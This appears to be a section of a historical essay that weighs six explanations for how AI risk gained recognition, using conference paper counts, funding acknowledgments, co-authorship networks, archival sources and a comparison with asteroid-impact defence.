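Suppose a piece of evidence would turn up 95 percent of the time if an explanation were true and 50 percent of the time if it were false. Finding it multiplies the explanation's odds by only 1.9, but failing to find it divides them by 10, so this is a hoop test. If the figures are instead 20 percent and 1 percent, finding the evidence multiplies the odds by 20, and failing to find it lowers them by about a fifth, so this is a smoking gun. Much of the evidence on how AI risk gained recognition consists of letters, memories and old emails, which survive partly by luck. A letter in which a researcher said that Elon Musk's warnings led them to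 change topic would be a smoking gun, but failing to find one proves little.

The addendum also cites the political scientist Sherry Zaks, who argued that rival explanations need not exclude each other. Here they don't, since progress in AI could have made donors more generous and reporters more interested. The tests are therefore better for finding what each cause contributed than for eliminating five of the six explanations.

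### What each explanation predicts

If progress in AI caused the change, researchers should have revised their forecasts soon after an advance and then turned their attention to the risk. People with no connection to Bostrom, Tallinn or LessWrong should also have changed their minds. A very surprising advance that did not change researchers' opinions would count against this explanation, as would a surge of interest while AI was stagnating.

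Entrepreneurs can get credit only for interest that came after their institutes, research agendas and invitations. If the entrepreneurs caused that interest, the first researchers to take up the problem should be people they had approached. If researchers whom nobody had approached took it up at the same time, the entrepreneurs were probably following a trend.

Funding should be the easiest cause to trace, because researchers thank their funders in print. If funding drove the growth of work on machine intelligence risk, grants should come before papers, and the topic should shrink when a funder disappears. Growth mainly among people without such grants would count against funding as the main cause.

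If an online community started and shaped the field, it should have worked out the arguments before they reached print, and its members should be among the earliest authors of research papers. Its favorite topics should then have spread through the field. If the field grew mostly by working on other topics, the community may have started it without shaping it.

The famous warnings date mostly from 2014. If they led researchers to study the risk, work on it should have increased within a few years, and those researchers should remember the warnings as a reason. The explanation would be weaker if interest was already rising before May 2014, or if it stayed flat for a long time afterward.

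If a new description of the risk drew researchers to it, the description should come into use before the papers multiply, and newcomers should choose the problems that it picks out. An earlier period in which the same description was available and nothing happened would be the strongest evidence against this explanation. Such a period began in 1960, when Wiener described the danger as a machine with the wrong purpose, so a good description was not enough on its own.

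### Ten conferences, 2020 to 2025

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, measured the field to find out whether AI safety research deals with harm to Black people. They collected 69,290 papers from the main programs of ten conferences, including four on machine learning or AI in general, three on language processing and three on ethics and society. They used a language model to classify each paper by its title and abstract as safety, ethics, reliability or everything else. A second, more detailed pass removed papers that treated safety or ethics as a side issue. They define safety narrowly, as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophe.

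By this count, the ten conferences accepted 34 safety papers in 2020, or 0.5 percent of the total, and 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4 percent. The conferences themselves grew from 6,946 papers to 20,160, which accounts for part of the increase:

$$\frac{1282}{34} \approx 37.7 \approx \underbrace{13.0}_{\text{growth in share}} \times \underbrace{2.9}_{\text{growth of the conferences}}$$

If safety had kept its 2020 share of accepted papers, the conferences would have accepted about 99 safety papers in 2025. The other 1,180 or so reflect a change in what researchers work on or in how they describe it.

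*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, uses a similar method on 55,794 papers from the three biggest machine learning conferences. Its coverage starts a year earlier and continues into 2026.

| Year | Safety papers at three conferences | Safety papers at ten conferences |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 (0.3%) | Not counted |
| 2020 | 26 (0.7%) | 34 (0.5%) |
| 2021–2022 | 79 (0.8%) | 126 (0.7%) |
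| 2023 | 101 (1.5%) | 160 (1.5%) |
| 2024 | 370 (4.2%) | 580 (4.0%) |
| 2025 | 744 (6.1%) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
| 2026 | 999 (8.3%), from two of the three | Not counted |

Both counts turn upward most sharply between 2023 and 2024. The counts are not fully independent, because the ten conferences in one include the three in the other, and both studies used DeepSeek models and nearly the same categories. Silva and Oduro checked their labels with a model from another family. The two models agreed on whether to keep a paper in the first pass 98 percent of the time, but on whether safety or ethics was central enough to count only 85 percent of the time. One of the researchers judged 131 disagreements and sided with the study's labels in 73 percent of them. Nobody checked for errors that both models made. Random errors of this size could not produce a 13-fold rise in share, though a model may recognize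 safety work more easily now that researchers mention safety in their abstracts.

The timing fits an effect of ChatGPT. Researchers had submitted their papers for some of the main 2023 conferences before OpenAI released it in November 2022, and the 2024 conferences were the first for which everyone had more than half a year to respond to it. But the statement on extinction, Hinton's resignation and the announcement of the Bletchley summit all fell within the same months, so conference counts cannot separate their effects from ChatGPT's. Sharp turns are also common in this field. Khanbayov and Kurban found them for many topics unrelated to risk.

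The low numbers before 2023 are more informative. In 2019, only nine of the 2,701 papers accepted at three conferences were on safety. The famous warnings of 2014 and the Puerto Rico meeting of 2015 may have made the subject more respectable, but they did not quickly make it a common topic at these conferences.

### What the new papers study

Of the 2,182 safety papers that Silva and Oduro found, 72 percent are about interpretability, alignment training or red-teaming (trying to make a system misbehave to find its weaknesses). Only 28, or 1.3 percent, are mainly about controlling untrustworthy systems, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risks. Most of the papers are therefore about problems that a researcher can study without expecting a machine takeover.

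The online community's oldest research program, the theoretical work on idealized machines known as "agent foundations", hardly grew. The Singularity Institute had favored this work. It accounted for about six papers in 2020 and eight in 2025, while its share of safety papers fell from 17.6 percent to 0.6 percent.

Red-teaming and alignment training grew along with chatbots, which suggests that progress in AI did more than alarm researchers. It also gave them something to experiment on, which Michie's colleagues in 1972 did not have. Companies also need chatbots that refuse dangerous requests, whatever their employees think about extinction, so some of the growth is weak evidence that the field has recognized AI risk in the sense that Turing, Wiener and Good meant.

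Silva and Oduro conclude that the field's idea of safety leaves out harm to Black people. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that their definitions put most research on bias in the ethics category, so they also checked the wording of all 254 papers that focus on race, in every category. Only three describe the racial harm in the vocabulary of safety.

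### Who paid for them

The LessWrong post also reports a search of the papers' affiliations and acknowledgments for a list of safety organizations, AI companies and funders. Five of the nine papers from 2019 had such a connection, as did 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose full text was available. The number of connected papers therefore grew 30-fold, while the number with no known connection grew about 200-fold, from 4 to 804. Open Philanthropy was the most common philanthropic funder, credited in 120 papers, compared with 10 for the next.

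Nine papers are too few for a reliable percentage, and the search missed an estimated 10 percent of affiliations. It also couldn't detect funding for the training of students who later published elsewhere. Still, a fall from more than half to about 16 percent is hard to explain if safety money were driving most of the recent growth. The FTX Future Fund collapsed in November 2022, yet the number of safety papers at the three conferences doubled the following year. This is only weak evidence against the funding explanation, because other donors remained. Funding explains the field's early years well but the period after 2023 much less well.

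### The safety and ethics camps

Publication records count against the idea that safety researchers were ethics researchers using a new label. Ethics papers rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, and their share of papers at the ten conferences stayed at roughly 5 to 7 percent, so ethics research did not shrink as safety research grew.

The other evidence comes from *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, in which Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keyword lists and a language model to narrow these to 6,442 papers on safety or ethics. They then linked researchers who had written a paper together, leaving out those with only one paper, which gave a network of 4,564 people. 83.1 percent of collaborations were between people in the same camp. Among pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher,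 16.9 percent were within five co-authorship links of each other, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels were assigned at random.

Some of the findings are weaker than they first appear. Roytburg and Miller found that the best-connected 1 percent of authors lay on 58 percent of the shortest routes between the safety and ethics camps, but the figure was still 52.9 percent when they shuffled the labels. Most of this apparent dependence on a few people therefore comes from the shape of the network and has little to do with safety and ethics. The camps also overlap, since about half of the 4,564 researchers had written papers that matched keywords from both lists.

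The network therefore shows two groups that mostly work separately, with many people who have some interest in both. It can't show where safety researchers came from, because it begins in 2020 and contains no other kind of paper. Tracing the same people's earlier publications would be a better test. If most of them had worked on language models, that would favor the explanation based on progress in AI, and if most had been students in programs like MATS, it would favor the one based on the community and its donors.

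### Counts that go back further

Evidence on the earlier years is thinner. In *AI safety*, Juric and colleagues (2020) counted publications from 1985 to 2019 in Scopus and other databases. They found that work on ethics began to increase in 2003, that the field as a whole grew markedly from 2015, and that almost nothing was published on policy before 2018. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), which examined 172 papers and coded 85 of them fully, also found that publishing started in earnest around 2015. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found growth from 2016 in their set of 383 papers, and assumed that the spread of neural networks partly explained it.

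Three studies pointing to 2015 or 2016 are weaker evidence for the Puerto Rico meeting and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* than they appear, because all of them count papers without dividing by the size of the field, which was growing very fast. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) found that five leading conferences published 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024. A topic that kept the same share would have had about ten times as many papers in 2024. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, studied 106,622 papers from 2000 to 2024 and also found that growth sped up after 2015. The three studies therefore can't show how much of the increase after 2015 was specific to safety.

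### What the counts miss

Conference papers are a poor record of a subject that developed on forums and in books. *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (Riedel and Deibel, 2020) lists research on "transformative" AI, collected by asking safety organizations what they had produced and by following references in review articles. It includes 92 traditionally formatted technical works from 2019, about ten times the number of safety papers at the three conferences that year. The database uses a different definition, but most of the gap probably comes from preprints, workshops and smaller venues.

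The trend in their database also depends on whether blog posts are counted. Technical works fell from 92 in 2019 to 82 in 2020, but with blog posts included the total rose from 125 to 161. Riedel and Deibel could not explain the fall and warned readers not to conclude much from it. A commenter objected that the list favored people at known safety organizations over equally relevant researchers elsewhere. That would be a serious fault in a test of whether the community caused the field's growth, because a list compiled by asking the community will mostly contain its own members' work.

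Another difficulty is that people have called roughly the same problem machine takeover, friendly AI, control and alignment. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched for words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align" alongside terms for AI, which would miss the titles of Wiener's 1960 article and Good's 1965 paper. Their search also returned many papers on other subjects, and the largest group concerns noisy or unusual data.

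Experts can disagree widely about how to classify the same papers, even when they use careful definitions. Silva and Oduro compared their first-pass labels with those of Roytburg and Miller on papers that both had collected. Of 1,882 papers that *Mind the Gap!* labeled safety, Silva and Oduro put 27 percent in safety, 31 percent in reliability, 32 percent in general machine learning and 10 percent in ethics. The measured growth of "AI safety" can therefore be large or moderate, depending on whether reliability research, such as work on recognizing blurry photographs, counts as safety research.

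### Archives that could decide more

Private letters can sometimes show why somebody started or avoided a subject, which published papers can't. Powell's history of the 1972 meeting used Michie's correspondence and the Rockefeller Foundation's records, which is how historians know what McCarthy thought beforehand. The most valuable letters would date from 1974 to 1976, when Michie tried to reconvene the group on the Greek island of Spetsai. Some of his colleagues may have written back to explain why they would not come. If they wrote that the subject would embarrass them, that would support the stigma explanation. If they wrote that it was too early, the delay would look more like Stent's prematurity, and complaints about travel money would support the explanation based on sponsors. The completed questionnaires from Michie's poll, if anyone kept them, would also show how many people answered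 the question about takeover.

The mailing lists are easier to read, but people have mainly used them to find out who said something first, such as who came up with the paperclip example. A better test would compare the names of people who posted on the Extropians and SL4 lists with the names on the 2015 letter and early safety papers. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. The Extropians' public archive starts in 1996, so it can't show how subscribers reacted to Vinge's 1993 talk.

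Funders' files could provide something close to an experiment. The Future of Life Institute turned down most of the proposals it received in 2015. If its reviewers scored them all, researchers just below the cutoff would have been about as interested and able as those just above it, and the main difference would be the money. If both groups did similar amounts of safety research over the next ten years, the grants mattered less than the interest that made people apply. The institute has published the winners, but this comparison would also require records of the rejected applicants.

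Researchers could use peer reviews to test how far reviewers resist the subject. ICLR, one of the largest machine learning conferences, posts its reviews online, including those of rejected submissions. Researchers could check whether reviewers call papers on loss of control speculative more often than they do papers on other untested ideas. But these reviews come from the last decade or so, and the longest part of the delay came earlier.

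### A risk that moved faster: asteroids

Comparing AI risk with another unfamiliar danger can show which features of AI risk were unusual. Like AI risk, asteroid impact threatens everyone, sounds like science fiction, and lacked a modern catastrophe to persuade people. Yet those who warned about asteroids got a government program much sooner.

In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his geologist son Walter, and two chemists reported a surprising amount of iridium in clay from the time the dinosaurs disappeared. Iridium is rare in the Earth's crust but more common in asteroids. They proposed that an asteroid impact had spread dust around the globe and caused the extinction. Scientists then began to take the hazard of impacts seriously.

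A few astronomers were already looking for asteroids that come near the Earth. The first major search started in 1973, according to The Space Review's *A History of Near-Earth Objects Research* (2022). *History and Current Programs* describes another search, which Eugene and Carolyn Shoemaker began at Palomar Observatory in 1982 and which photographed about 3,000 square degrees of sky a month. Congress became concerned and asked NASA to hold a workshop on how to speed up the work. The resulting report, NASA's *The Spaceguard Survey* (1992), proposed an international network of telescopes that would raise discoveries from a few a month to as many as a thousand. The network would also cut the time needed for a nearly complete census of the large Earth-crossing asteroids from several centuries to about 25 years.

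Next, in 1993, the Shoemakers and David Levy discovered a comet that had broken into pieces, which hit Jupiter in July 1994 while astronomers around the world watched. That year the International Astronomical Union recommended putting the search under some form of international authority, and in March 1996 supporters founded the Spaceguard Foundation, according to SpaceDaily. NASA's *NEO Survey Workgroup Report* estimated that about 2,000 near-Earth objects were more than a kilometer wide and that astronomers had found only about 7 percent of them.

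NASA began its search program in 1998, in the wake of the comet, according to *NASA's Near-Earth Object Observations Program* (Fast, Landis and Johnson 2023). That year astronomers briefly thought that an asteroid called 1997 XF11 might hit the Earth in 2028, until further calculations ruled it out (JPL, *Twenty Years of Tracking Near-Earth Objects*). By 2023 astronomers knew of more than 30,000 near-Earth objects, and NASA-funded work had made over 98 percent of the discoveries since 1998. NASA took on responsibility for defending the planet in 2016, three years after a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk (Conway, Yeomans and Rosenburg, *A History of Near-Earth Objects Research*).

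NASA's program began 18 years after Alvarez's iridium paper, while the first government institute for AI safety came 72 years after Turing's broadcasts. The difference shrinks if we count from 1932, 66 years before NASA's program, when astronomers discovered Apollo, the first asteroid they recognized as crossing the Earth's orbit. That discovery wasn't a warning, but Turing's broadcasts weren't a research proposal either. The clearest contrast is in what happened once evidence arrived, since NASA had a plan with a target and a schedule 12 years after the iridium paper.

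Astronomers could count the objects they had found, estimate how many were missing and calculate an orbit decades ahead. The first step needed only telescopes and people, a space agency already existed to run the program, and no industry had to give anything up. AI risk had none of these advantages in 1980, and it still has no equivalent of the astronomers' census.

The name "Spaceguard" came from a novel by Arthur C. Clarke, and Congress and NASA still acted, so a link with science fiction is not enough to keep a risk off the agenda. The comet fits Birkland's theory, because a group with a proposal was ready to use it. But Congress had asked for the workshop before anyone knew about the comet, so the impact probably sped up a process already under way. This is a single case, and people remember it because it succeeded.

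The last table compares the six explanations for the recognition of AI risk with the evidence and lists what could still strengthen or weaken each one.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it | What could test it further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in AI | Selman's colleagues changed their minds after machines learned to see, and safety papers multiplied after ChatGPT | It doesn't explain the groups founded in 2000 and 2005 | Following safety researchers back through their earlier papers |
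| Entrepreneurs | The 2015 meeting, research agenda and grants came before most of the growth | Michie was persistent and failed, and conferences had few safety papers as late as 2019 | Invitations and letters from 2014 and 2015 |
| Money | Five of the nine conference papers from 2019 had a link to a safety organization or funder | In 2026 only 150 of 954 did | Later careers of people whose 2015 proposals failed |
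| Online community | Arguments such as the paperclip example were on mailing lists before they were in print | Its oldest research program hardly grew at conferences | Matching names on the lists with early authors |
| Famous voices | AI became associated with existential risk on Twitter in late 2014 | Progress in machine perception came first, and few conference papers followed | Researchers' private emails from 2014 and 2015 |
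| New description | *Concrete Problems* came before most of the growth, and most new papers study problems of that practical kind | Wiener had a similar description in 1960 | Tracking how individual researchers renamed their own work |
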